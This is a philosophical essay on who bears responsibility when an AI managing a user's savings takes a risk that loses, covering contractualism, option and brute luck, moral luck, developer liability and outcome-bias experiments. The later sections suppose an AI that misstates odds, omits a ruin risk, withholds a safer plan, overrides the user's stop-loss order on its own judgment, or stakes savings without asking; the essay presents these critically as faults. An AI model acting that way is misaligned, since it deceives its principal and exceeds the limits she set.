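Many writers on AI ethics hold that users and designers share responsibility for what an AI does. Thoma thinks this is hard to defend when the perspectives of users and designers call for different designs. If a designer makes cars cautious because drivers want them that way, more people will almost certainly die in total, and it seems unfair to hold the designer responsible for that total. If the designer makes the cars risk-neutral instead, a car may take a risk its owner would never have taken, and it seems unfair to hold the owner responsible. Negotiating wouldn't remove the problem, because users and designers would first have to agree on whether they were discussing one choice or thousands.

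Thoma sees drawbacks either way. Reasonable people disagree about risk, so there is a case for letting each user choose her own setting, especially as users often have to live with the results. But designers are choosing for thousands of people, and if they match each user's level of caution, they ignore a foreseeable effect of that choice. Letting designers or regulators decide would avoid this, but it would give companies and governments control over decisions that individuals used to make. Thoma doesn't think the answer is obvious and suggests it may depend on the context.

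For personal savings, the user's perspective seems stronger, because an AI can apply a different setting to each account. The designer still has to watch how many accounts hold the same asset, since no individual customer can see or control that.

### The people who are sure to lose

Even if the plan suits all 1,000 people, anyone deciding whether to offer it knows that about 400 of them will lose $80,000 each if their results are independent. Philosophers disagree about whether such foreseeable losses count against a policy that improves everyone's prospects.

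Under the ex ante Pareto principle, one should choose an option if it gives every person higher expected utility than any other option. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends this principle within contractualism, the theory associated with T. M. Scanlon on which an act is right if and only if one can justify it to each person. Contractualists compare individual complaints without adding them together, so they would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a headache.

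In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) sets out Frick's view before criticising it. In the main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 will die if all receive it.

On the ex post view, a child who dies has the strongest complaint, so one should choose the vaccine that paralyses a leg. Frick's ex ante view discounts each complaint by how likely the harm was. If full health scores 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the riskier vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child and the safer one 8. Whatever happens, one can justify the riskier vaccine to each child as the best choice for that child given what anyone knew. But Frick would not accept a vaccine if the doctors already knew which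 1,000 children it would fail.

For Ana's plan, the ex ante and ex post views give different answers only when the loss matters more than the gain but less than 1.5 times as much. The losers can complain of losing $80,000, but if nobody had received the plan, the would-be winners could complain of missing $150,000. When every dollar matters equally, the complaint about missing out is larger, so even an ex post contractualist could approve the plan. When the loss matters more than 1.5 times as much as the gain, the plan isn't in anyone's interest even ex ante, so it fails on both views. This assumes that a complaint depends only on how much someone gains or loses. Giving extra weight to people who end up badly off would strengthen the losers' side. Unlike the children, the customers chose this gamble, which weakens the losers' complaints on either view.

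Rüger argues that the ex ante view allows the kind of adding-up that contractualists want to avoid. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, and someone has to choose where he shoots. He can fire at the one weak box and kill the person inside, or at the 25 strong boxes and slightly disfigure those hostages, leaving each with a score of 9.5 out of 10. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist saves her, because her death is far worse than any single disfigurement. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. Each hostage's expected score is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the strong ones, so the ex ante view requires sacrificing the person in the weak box.

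Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make this difference. The verdict also depends on how many hostages there are, although adding more doesn't make anyone's injury worse.

A similar problem could arise with Ana's plan if 400 accounts had a fault that would certainly make their trades fail. If the AI had a list of those accounts, it would warn their owners. If it had lost the list, each customer would again have a 40% chance of losing, and the ex ante view would allow the plan even though 400 particular people were already certain to lose. This seems less troubling than the hostage case, because the AI can tell the customers about the lost list and let them decide for themselves.

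The example also shows that a person's prospects depend on how we describe her. "The person in the weak box" is certain to die if the villain shoots at it, but Zeta has only a 1 in 26 chance of being that person. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is not completely defined and explores two ways to complete it.

Frick's view faces another difficulty when helping one person leaves others at risk. A mining company can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the money cutting 100 other miners' risk of death from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, because no one else has as much at stake. But with 1,000 other miners, choosing the rescue would mean 20 more deaths among them on average, and Frick concedes that the theory must then be combined with a principle that counts the overall loss of life. Rüger replies that an ex post contractualist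 could use the same principle.

*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the choice between the two views as a dilemma. If people can object to actual outcomes, it is hard to justify the risks of most public policy. If they can object only to expected outcomes, contractualism starts to look like ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why the victims of a justified risky practice should receive compensation. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under. Ana's 1,000 customers all wanted the risk, so for them this proposal would probably count only the losses.

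### Deciding as if one knew the result

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against the ex ante Pareto principle in a different way. Teresa, a well-meaning stranger, can give one of two medicines to Adam and Bill, two children who are going blind. The first leaves both with considerably impaired sight (a score of 0.8 each). The second fully preserves one child's sight (1) but leaves the other child's severely impaired (0.65). Each child is equally likely to be the one whose sight is preserved, so the second medicine gives each an expected score of 0.825, and the principle favours it.

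Teresa, however, gives extra weight to whoever ends up worse off. If she knew which of Adam and Bill would be the lucky one, she would choose the equal medicine for the other's sake. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that she should therefore choose it even without knowing. Their principle of full information is that if someone would rightly rank two options the same way whichever possible outcome they knew would occur, they should rank them that way before they know.

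The argument doesn't count against the version of the plan with a 40% chance of everyone losing, because in that version all 1,000 accounts hold the same asset. Someone who knew the asset would rise would order the plan for everyone, and someone who knew it would fall would order it for nobody. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say their argument implies nothing when only one person's interests are at stake or when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated.

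Strictly, the principle doesn't apply to independent results either. All 1,000 plans might succeed, and anyone who knew this in advance should choose the plan. The chance of this is less than 1 in 10^221, but the principle covers every state with a positive probability. One could amend it to ignore very remote possibilities, but would then have to set a threshold.

The argument does apply if exactly 400 plans must fail. Someone in Teresa's position would then compare an outcome where 600 people have $250,000 and 400 have $20,000 with one where all 1,000 have $100,000. She would refuse the plan if she gave each dollar lost more than about 2.8 times the weight of each dollar gained. She might also think the unequal result is less unfair because everyone had an equal chance, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that this could be enough to make a gamble preferable.

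But Teresa is a stranger, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that respect for autonomy would oblige her to follow even informed adults' wishes, partly because the medicine is hers to give. That reason doesn't apply to Ana's AI, because the savings belong to Ana. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also accept that a decision-maker may well have good reason to do what everyone prefers when each person has asked it to serve their expected interests, as Ana has asked her AI to do.

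A regulator deciding whether to allow Ana's plan could have a reason that her AI lacks to worry about the 400 losers. In 2009, a US task force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that the expected harms to each woman modestly outweighed the benefits. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve similarly argue that the task force's members, as public officials, should also have considered the women who would end up worst off.

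Everyone's agreement also means less if people agree for conflicting reasons. Mongin (2016) calls this spurious unanimity and says it has no normative standing. If half the customers ordered the plan because they expected interest rates to fall, and the other half because they expected them to rise, at least half would be wrong about why it was a good bet. In the original case, all the customers relied on the same accurate odds.

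### Combining different attitudes to risk

An AI that manages each account separately doesn't have to combine its customers' attitudes to risk, but someone who sets one policy for all of them does. One method is to calculate the policy's value to each person, using that person's own attitude, and then add up those values. The other is to add up everyone's outcomes first and then evaluate the total using one collective attitude to risk.

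These methods can give opposite answers. If all 1,000 people use p^2.5 and their results are independent, adding up the individual values gives about $84 million, less than the $100 million they already have. Applying p^2.5 to the total gives about $155 million, because the total will almost certainly be close to $158 million. If they all hold the same asset, both methods give $84 million.

Mogensen argues that respecting people's attitudes to risk means starting with the individual values. His example draws one of 100 tickets to decide what Afryea and Beom-seok receive:

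| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble E: Afryea | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble E: Beom-seok | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble F: Afryea | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble F: Beom-seok | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Both people have the preferences Allais described, so both prefer F. But for every ticket, E and F pay the same two prizes and differ at most in who gets which. Someone who cares only about how good the outcome is should be indifferent, while someone who wants to justify the choice to each person should pick F. Mogensen concludes that ranking gambles by their value to each person is incompatible with consequentialism, the view that only the value of outcomes matters.

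Richard Pettigrew, who prefers to apply a collective risk attitude to the total, replied that we have to justify only the risk function to the people affected, not the final choice. Mogensen finds this unconvincing because every risk function permits E in this example, so citing the one Afryea and Beom-seok share wouldn't explain to them why they got the gamble they both liked less.

Adding up individual values works for a fixed group such as Ana's 1,000 customers, but not when a policy affects who will exist. On Mogensen's view, a person has no level of well-being in an outcome where she never exists, so we can't calculate what the gamble is worth to her. One possible fix is to assume in turn that each possible population exists, value it using its members' risk-weighted prospects, and then apply the risk function again across the populations.

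Mogensen gives a counterexample with three equally likely states and r(p) = p²:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | Doesn't exist | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | Doesn't exist |

Each state has a different population, and the gamble scores 4 + (2/3)² × 6 = 6.67. If the only change is that Csaba exists in state 3 and has a life worth living, with a score of 1, then states 2 and 3 have the same population and the repaired rule groups them together. It discounts for risk once within that group and again across the populations, so the gamble's score falls to 4.56 even though the change gave Csaba a good life.

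Mogensen knows of no rule that respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable results when it can vary. One could count only the people who are certain to exist, but then those attitudes would be largely irrelevant to decisions about the far future. One could also treat never existing as a well-being of zero, but he does not find that credible. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, consider choices that affect who exists but not how many people do, and combine each person's final well-being with her expected well-being if she exists. Using expected well-being avoids the double discount, but it does not separately account for a person's own risk function.

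## Who answers for a loss that was nobody's mistake?

When Ana's plan fails, someone has to bear the $80,000 loss. It could be Ana, the customers whose plans succeeded, the company that built her AI, or the public. Whether anyone deserves blame is a separate question, because a person can fairly bear a loss even if she did nothing wrong.

### The case for leaving the loss with Ana

The best-known argument comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. He used "option luck" for gains or losses from a deliberate gamble, where the person ought to have seen the risk coming and could have turned it down. "Brute luck" covers how all other risks turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* gives suddenly going blind from a genetic condition as an example of bad brute luck, and buying a winning lottery ticket as an example of good option luck. Ana's loss is bad option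 luck because she knew about the 40% chance and could have kept her $100,000.

Dworkin was writing about what members of a society owe each other. He thought it would be unjust to tax lucky gamblers to compensate unlucky ones, because people should accept what they must give up for the lives they choose. A safe life means giving up the chance of large gains. A cautious neighbour who kept her $100,000 gave up a 60% chance of $250,000. If the public topped Ana up to $100,000 whenever her gamble failed, she would have the neighbour's safety and still have the chance of $250,000.

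He also argued that if winners had to share with losers, nobody would gamble, and people who like a risky life could no longer have one. That is plausible for a lottery, where the average ticket loses money, but much less so for Ana's plan. If 1,000 customers pooled their results, and those results were independent, each winner would give up about $92,000 and each loser would receive about $138,000. Everyone would still come out well ahead, so plenty of people would sign up.

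Some writers would require this kind of sharing. Fleurbaey's *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets* (2007) attributes to Julian Le Grand the view that people should bear only the average consequences of their risky decisions. On that view, Ana should have $158,000 whether her plan succeeds or fails.

### Equally careful, unequally lucky

Suppose Marta orders the same plan on the same day as Ana, after thinking about it just as carefully. Marta ends up with $250,000 and Ana with $20,000. Dworkin sees no injustice in this, but all-luck egalitarians do, because Ana is not responsible for how her gamble turned out.

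Fleurbaey argues that nobody is responsible for being lucky or unlucky. If people are responsible for what they control, gamblers are responsible for gambling but not for losing, unless they cheat. The same holds if people are responsible for their tastes, because someone may like gambling but hardly anyone likes losing.

One reply is that Ana controlled whether she ended up worse off, because she controlled whether she gambled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Justice and Bad Luck* describes a gambler who would not have been worse off than the other person if he had declined. The reply works when we compare Ana with her cautious neighbour, but not when we compare her with Marta. Ana ended up $230,000 behind Marta, and would still have been $150,000 behind if she had refused the gamble.

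Fleurbaey seems right that Ana isn't responsible for the luck itself, but it doesn't follow that someone else should pay for it. He shows this with two ways of comparing people. The first compares how well off each person would be, with her present resources and luck, if she had behaved like the most cautious people. Ana would have $100,000, the same as her neighbour, so she has no claim to compensation and bears the extra risk she took. The second compares people as if they had all had average luck. By that comparison, the gamblers should share their results, as Le Grand would also recommend.

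Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on justice and luck, notes that one can also hold a mixed view. The gap between Ana and Marta might be unjust, but leaving it alone might still be better overall because both chose to gamble. Either way, the money in question is Marta's. Even an all-luck egalitarian has no reason to conclude from the gap alone that Ana's AI, or the company that built it, owes Ana anything.

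### When refusing would not have helped

Making a well-informed choice isn't enough to make someone answerable for a loss that follows. Vallentyne (2002), in *Brute Luck, Option Luck, and Equality of Initial Opportunities*, imagines two travellers in a storm who know that lightning is equally likely to strike them whether they stop or carry on. Both stop, and lightning strikes one of them. His choice was fully informed, but it didn't change the risk, so his injury is still brute luck.

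More often, the choice makes some difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a farmer who must choose between a 75% chance of losing his crop to cold and a 70% chance of losing it to flooding. If he takes the first risk and cold destroys the crop, his loss is mostly brute luck, because he could have avoided that risk only by taking another that was almost as bad. Vallentyne agrees that the answer should depend on how much influence a person had, but doubts that there is any plausible method for dividing a loss between the two kinds of luck. Ana's case is easy because refusing would have cut her chance of losing $80,000 from 40% to zero.

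The consequences she would have faced by refusing also matter. A person can avoid most lightning by lying on the ground whenever she is outdoors, but Vallentyne thinks this possibility is irrelevant when lying down would be unreasonable. In the version where Ana will be destitute with anything less than $200,000, nobody will stop her from refusing a gamble, but refusing means certain destitution. If she gambles and loses, it would be harsh to tell her that she could have declined.

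How Ana got into that position also matters. Vallentyne's test covers a person's whole life, so a borrower whose legs a loan shark is about to break may have been able to avoid this by not borrowing from him. If Ana owes the $200,000 because of an earlier reckless bet, she is responsible for more of her loss than if she owes it because of an illness.

"Reasonable" is hard to define, though. Vallentyne describes someone who can either get an education and live a wonderful life or become a drug addict and live a terrible one. Only the education is a reasonable choice, so she can't reasonably avoid the wonderful life, and that life counts as brute luck even though she freely chose it. Similarly, if Ana's only reasonable choice is the one that serves her best, and the plan served her better than keeping her money, then refusing was unreasonable and her loss was brute luck. The better the odds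 her AI found, the less she would answer for the loss, which can't be right. It makes more sense to count an alternative as reasonable when it is good enough, as $100,000 in the bank surely is.

Martin Sandbu's proposal, which Vallentyne mentions, avoids some of this difficulty. It counts luck as brute luck only if it is present in the least risky reasonable option. For the original Ana, that option is keeping her money, which involves no luck, so her whole loss is option luck.

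### Ruin

Some losses seem too severe for any choice to justify. Fleurbaey describes a motorcyclist who takes off his helmet for a while to feel the wind in his hair. He has an accident while it is off, falls into a coma, and will die without a very expensive operation. He knew the risk and could easily have avoided it, but few people would leave him to die because he can't pay. Fleurbaey attributes this reluctance to the man having fallen below the level of a decent life and to the penalty being out of proportion to his fault.

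A follower of Dworkin can answer that we should help the motorcyclist out of charity, but that he can't demand it as a matter of justice. He could have worn the helmet or bought insurance, and it seems unfair to make careful riders pay because he did neither. Dworkin also treats buying or declining insurance as a gamble, so brute luck can become option luck when someone could have insured against it. Michael Otsuka has questioned this step. It clearly fails if the insurance was unreasonably expensive or no payment could make up for the loss.

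Vallentyne takes a position in between. He holds that a society may justly either leave gamblers with their losses or tax the winners to compensate the losers, provided that everyone knows the rules before they gamble. Justice requires sharing only when it makes people's opportunities more valuable at the outset. Sharing would have that effect for the very cautious customers who would each refuse the plan alone but accept it if they pooled independent results.

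None of this gets the original Ana her money back, because she still has $20,000 in savings and can presumably live decently. If she couldn't, her need would give her a strong claim to help from the public, and that claim would be just as strong if she had never used an AI.

### When a chosen loss belongs to the chooser

From these objections, we can put together four conditions for saying that the loss is Ana's own:

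- She knew the odds, including how bad the worst outcome could be.
- She understood what those odds and outcomes meant for her.
- She was free to refuse.
- Refusing would have left her with a reasonable alternative.

Knowledge needs its own place on the list because a person can sometimes avoid a danger without being able to foresee it. Vallentyne's example is someone in the late 1970s who could have avoided AIDS by abstaining from unprotected sex, but had no way of knowing that the disease existed. Similarly, Ana could always have avoided a risk that her AI never mentioned, simply by refusing the plan, but she had no reason to. Understanding is separate again. A customer may be able to repeat "40%" and still think of it as something that won't happen to her. (The law has its own tests of consent, which don't always match these conditions.)

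The conditions can also fail by different amounts. If her AI said 60% and the truth was 50%, it misled her, but the plan was still worth $135,000 on average and a risk-neutral Ana would have ordered it anyway, so it is hard to see why someone else should cover the whole $80,000. If the truth was 30%, she would have refused, and the case that the loss isn't hers is much stronger.

After the plan fails, Ana will probably wish she had refused. Fleurbaey gives regret like this some weight. He imagines an evaluator who already knows how everything will turn out. This evaluator thinks people who are going to lose are making a mistake when they gamble, unless they enjoy risk so much that they won't regret it even after losing. The evaluator therefore sees no need to respect the choices of ordinary gamblers, who wouldn't have gambled if they had known the outcome.

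But nobody who gambles knows the result in advance. If that were enough to undo a choice, no gamble could belong to the person who took it. Marta didn't know the result either when she ordered the plan, and nobody thinks her $250,000 shows she didn't really agree to it. So all four conditions can hold even if the person regrets the result.

Regret can still be a useful clue. If Ana says "I wish it had worked", we learn only that she would rather have won. If she says "I never realised I could lose the money for my operation", that suggests she hadn't understood the plan. One way to tell such complaints apart is to ask whether they would also have been true if the plan had succeeded. A complaint about misunderstanding the odds would be, because the misunderstanding came before anyone knew the result.

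### Luck and blame

Many people find it obvious that nobody deserves blame for what they can't control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral luck calls this the Control Principle: we may morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. It follows that we shouldn't assess two people differently if they differ only in things they don't control.

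Yet we often seem to blame people for things they can't control. Suppose two normally careful drivers forget to have their brakes checked, and both cars' brakes fail. A child is in the first driver's path, while the second driver's road is empty. Most people would blame the first driver more, although neither controlled where the child was. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made this conflict famous as the problem of moral luck.

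Nagel thought the problem went far beyond results. People don't control the circumstances they face, the character they start out with, or the earlier causes of their choices. If all of these are excuses, no one can be blamed for anything. The same reasoning would excuse an AI that lied about the odds, since it didn't choose its training. To avoid this, many defenders of the Control Principle apply it only to results, but they then have to explain why it doesn't also apply to these other factors.

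A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel something that a bystander doesn't, including a wish that he had acted differently and perhaps a wish to make amends. Williams called this agent-regret. We may try to comfort the driver, but most of us would find it chilling if he felt no worse than the people on the pavement. Agent-regret isn't an admission of guilt, so Ana can feel it too, and wish she had kept her money without believing that she chose badly.

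Her AI took all the care it should have, so it is more like the lorry driver than the driver who neglected his brakes. But unlike her, the child had not agreed to the risk.

### Three replies, applied to Ana's AI

Michael Zimmerman tries to keep the Control Principle by separating what someone is responsible for from how blameworthy they are. On his view, a gunman who kills his victim is responsible for a death, while one whose target happens to trip out of the bullet's path is not. But both are equally blameworthy, because they did the same thing with the same intention.

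On this view, Ana's faithful AI shares responsibility for a gain of $150,000 if the plan succeeds and for a loss of $80,000 if it fails, and it deserves no blame in either case. If the AI had told her the plan had a 60% chance of success when its own estimate was 30%, it would deserve the same blame whether the plan succeeded or failed. The loss would only add to what it was responsible for.

Zimmerman goes further, saying that people can be blameworthy for what they would freely have done in other circumstances. On this view, an AI that told Ana the truth only because the odds were attractive, and would otherwise have lied, is as bad as one that did lie. Many philosophers think this goes too far. Nathan Hanna describes Jenny, who grew up in a peaceful utopia and never developed the traits she would need to resist a tyrant. She would collaborate with one, but she still seems less culpable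 than an actual collaborator. Whatever we think about blame, what an AI would do in other circumstances matters in practice, because a developer can run copies of it with unattractive odds and see whether they lie.

Others explain moral luck as a problem of evidence. We rarely know exactly what someone intended or how committed they were. A killer's success is some evidence that he was serious, while someone who tried to kill and failed might have been half-hearted. If we knew everything about both of them, we would judge them alike. Experiments suggest that people often reason in this way, inferring from the harm that the act was negligent.

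If Ana knows that the 60% figure was accurate, she should infer nothing from her result. If she is only 90% sure, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure was 30%, a loss should raise her suspicion from 10% to about 16%, and a win should lower it to about 5%. One result is therefore weak evidence about an honest-looking AI, but 1,000 independent results would show which figure was right.

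David Enoch supports this approach with the example of a basketball coach picking a player for the last shot of a tied game. We can assess her choice by the probabilities she had, whether or not the ball goes in. He thinks we have good reason to make moral assessments the same way, because how well someone chose given her circumstances is a better guide to what she will do next than the result is. Ana also wants to predict what her AI will do next when she decides whether to use it again.

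The remaining reply is that results do make people more blameworthy. Michael Moore points out that we resent people more when they cause harm than when they only risk it, and that we feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm are more blameworthy. Robert Hartman compares three people who set out to shoot someone. One sneezes and can't pull the trigger, one fires but hits a passing bird, and one hits her target. Hartman says the first is less blameworthy than the second because of luck in her circumstances, so by analogy the second should be less blameworthy than the third because of luck in the result. Critics can answer that neither the sneeze nor the bird makes a difference to blame.

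Otsuka's version is the most useful for Ana's case because he explains when results can matter. He holds that people are blameworthy only if they had enough control to avoid all blame. A careful driver who kills a dog that runs into the road is not to blame. A reckless driver is to blame either way, but perhaps more so if he hits a dog than if he gets home safely, because he chose to take the risk. Otsuka compares this to option luck.

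On this view, the AI that lied about the odds is more blameworthy if Ana loses. The faithful AI is not, even though it also knowingly took a risk. The reckless driver was in the wrong before he hit anything, because he put others at risk without good reason. But the faithful AI risked Ana's money because she asked it to, and she knew the odds, so it did nothing blameworthy that a bad result could make worse. The debate about moral luck therefore matters mainly for an AI that did something wrong.

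Success can also seem to excuse a fault. In a case based loosely on a real artist's life, Williams argues that if someone leaves his family to pursue his art, the work he goes on to produce may justify his decision, though not morally. An AI that staked Ana's savings without asking and won might appeal to the same idea. Ana may well be glad to have the $250,000, but she still has to decide whether to trust the AI with her savings again, and the win doesn't make that any safer.

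### What fault means for an AI

All of this assumes that an AI can deserve blame. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish four levels of responsibility. A driver who has a seizure and crashes into a bank is only causally responsible for the damage. We can attribute an action to someone who intended it, even if he didn't understand why he was doing it. Someone is answerable if he can give his reasons for acting, and accountable if he also understands their moral importance.

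In 2024, Clatterbuck and colleagues didn't expect accountable AI systems any time soon, and doubted that even the next systems would have more than causal responsibility. AI agents have since become much better at working independently, but that alone doesn't show that they understand why misleading Ana about her savings is wrong.

An AI can still be at fault in a more limited sense, when its conduct falls short of what its principal was entitled to rely on. We can judge that it told Ana the wrong odds without deciding whether it can feel guilt. If it gave her the wrong odds, something needs correcting, and a person or company may have to answer for it.

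Agent-regret is harder to apply to an AI. An AI's apology may not express anything it feels, and Ana would have little use for a confession of guilt from a system that did nothing wrong. A prompt, accurate account of the loss and of her options for the remaining $20,000 would help her more.

### Faults that do not depend on luck

If a faithful AI isn't at fault for a loss, we need to know what would count as a fault. Each of the following is a fault whether or not the plan succeeds.

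The AI is at fault if it misstates the odds. The obvious case is telling Ana 60% when its own estimate is 30%. It is also at fault if it says 60% without a good basis for any figure, even if 60% later turns out to be about right.

Suppose the plan really has a 60% chance of $250,000, a 35% chance of $20,000 and a 5% chance of leaving Ana with nothing. Its expected value is $157,000, only $1,000 less than the plan she thinks she is ordering. An AI that looks only at averages might treat the 5% risk as a detail and not mention it, and 95% of the time Ana would never find out, although for some people that risk would matter more than everything else in the plan.

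**The AI's own attitude to risk can affect which plans it offers.** The AI might also know of a safer plan, with a 60% chance of $180,000 and a 40% chance of $80,000, but not mention it because its average is $140,000, compared with $158,000 for the original plan. The original plan was worth $102,800 to the version of Ana who only just accepted it. By the same calculation, the safer plan is worth $80,000 + 0.36 × $100,000 = $116,000 to her. Everything the AI told her was accurate, and she agreed to the plan freely, but she took on more risk than she would have chosen from the full list.

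Ana orders the plan but tells her AI to sell if the account falls to $60,000. When it does, the AI holds on because it judges that the price will recover. Even if the price recovers and she ends up with $250,000, the AI has exposed her to a risk she had ruled out. If it thought the rule was bad, it should have said so before the plan began.

Someone could check for any of these without knowing how the plan ended. They are less likely to check after a win, because a customer with $250,000 has little reason to ask them to.

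### What passes to the developer

When an AI is at fault but can't be accountable, there may seem to be nobody left to hold responsible. Clatterbuck and colleagues set out an argument for such "responsibility gaps" that goes back to Robert Sparrow: neither the developer nor the user can control what an autonomous system does, and it makes no sense to hold the system itself morally responsible.

They prefer Sven Nyholm's answer that an AI usually acts as part of a team that includes people. In his example, an adult and a child rob a bank together. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the adult planned the robbery and is supervising, so the adult bears most or all of the responsibility. Users and developers can be in the adult's position.

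Who is responsible depends largely on who was supervising. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two crashes from 2016. In the first, a Tesla in autonomous mode hit a truck that its sensors hadn't detected. If the person inside was told to watch the road and take over when necessary, it could make sense to hold them accountable. In the second, a Google self-driving car hit a bus after wrongly predicting that the bus would give way. If the passenger was neither asked nor able to supervise, and Google was monitoring and updating the car, then Google was at least partly responsible, as it accepted.

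Ana's arrangement is partly like each of these. She chose the plan and could have refused it. But she couldn't check where the 60% came from or watch every trade, so responsibility for the estimate and the execution falls mainly on whoever built and monitored the AI. When the odds were right and the trades were correct, there is no gap in responsibility, because a gap requires something for which it seems fitting to hold somebody to account, and a loss from a fairly described 40% risk doesn't qualify.

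Developers can be at fault even if no individual plan looks suspicious. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish recklessness, where someone knows about a risk and doesn't take adequate precautions, from negligence, where someone doesn't know about the risk but perhaps should have. By this standard, a company that sold Ana's AI without testing whether its 60% forecasts come true about 60% of the time would be negligent. If it had tested them, found that they came true 30% of the time and sold the AI anyway, it would be reckless, even towards customers whose plans succeeded.

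Clatterbuck and colleagues say that to avoid negligence, developers should test extensively before release, including with different attitudes to risk, and make the results available to users. If users can then choose between versions with different levels of risk, they take on some of the responsibility for the risk they face. This applies Dworkin's argument to products and requires the same conditions, so a customer who picks an "aggressive" version without seeing how much it has lost in the past has accepted little of that responsibility.

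A developer could also decide to cover every loss, much as the lorry driver might want to make amends. For Ana's plan, this would cost an average of $32,000 per customer. The company would have to recover that through its prices, so in practice it would be selling insurance. Customers might well want to buy it, but a company that doesn't offer it hasn't wronged them, as long as they knew they would bear any losses themselves.

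Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a particularly bad outcome, the AI could tell the user how likely that outcome had been and ask whether she still wants it to make decisions like this. It's a good question, but if the AI asked it only after losses, the answers would mostly reflect regret. If Ana then told it to be more careful and Marta was never asked, two people who had wanted exactly the same thing would end up with different settings because of luck. It would be better to ask both of them before the result is known.

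## Is it a mistake to judge an agent by the result?

People tend to rate the same decision more highly when it turns out well, even if they know that only luck made the difference. Psychologists call this outcome bias. It is a mistake when the result adds no information about the decision, as when we already know the odds and exactly what the agent did. But Ana can't watch every trade, so her loss does give her some evidence, though weak, about whether her AI did its work properly.

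### One decision, two endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good.

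Seven of the eight students whom the researchers asked afterwards said they should ignore the result, yet all seven had rated the successful decisions higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the result, but it had affected their ratings.

A reader of a medical case may suspect that the doctor knew something the description left out, so Baron and Hershey also used bets on a fair roulette wheel. A man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Forty people rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30. When he gambled, they rated the decision 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated it 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, although he received $200 either way.

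The bias can even lead people to favour the worse decision. In another of their experiments, 111 students imagined a classmate choosing decks of cards for them both, with each of them winning $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red, and the mix in the other was unknown. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is short of reds, but not after a red one. Of the 29 students who read that the classmate drew red both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the classmate drew black both times, three became more willing and 12 less, even though this classmate had made the better decision.

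The original medical experiment was very small. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it online with 692 people and found the effect again.

### Paying for luck

People might judge a stranger's decision more carefully when their rating affects someone's pay. *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013) tested this with 304 economics students. In each of ten rounds, an agent chose either a sure amount or a gamble for a principal. Everyone then watched a die roll that decided the gamble's outcome, even if the agent had chosen the sure amount. The principal could divide up to $15 between the agent and an uninvolved third person. The experimenters provided this money and kept whatever was left, so the principal gained nothing by giving less.

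These are the average payments to the agent, from the simplest version of the researchers' statistical model:

| Agent's choice | The gamble won | The gamble lost |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | $12.24 | $4.22 |
| The sure amount | $8.32 | $10.17 |

The second row is more informative because the die had no effect on these principals' winnings, yet they paid the agent less when the gamble they had missed would have won. After adjusting for the principal's own winnings and for how good the choice was in advance, Gurdal and colleagues estimated the effect of the die at $1.67 when the agent had played safe and $4.42 when the agent had gambled.

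Principals did care about the choice itself, paying agents about 49 cents more for each extra dollar of expected gain. The best choice in the experiment was about $9 better in expectation than the worst, so it earned the agent about $4.40 more. A lucky roll after a gamble raised an agent's pay by about the same amount.

When disappointed principals gave the agent less, they gave the third person more, so they weren't simply in a bad mood with everyone. The effect was smaller but still present in two further versions with 250 students, in which principals paid part or all of the cost themselves.

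Investors behave in much the same way. In a laboratory experiment in Tilburg, the Netherlands, 67 principals each let an agent decide how much of 100 points to put into an asset with a one-third chance of a 250% profit and a two-thirds chance of a total loss. All the principals could see how much the agent had invested. Those who also saw the result before setting the agent's reward gave an average of 28.8 points after a win and 10.5 after a loss. Those who had to set the reward first gave about 19 points whether the investment later won or lost. Each pair stayed together for five rounds, so principals had a selfish reason to reward choices they wanted repeated.

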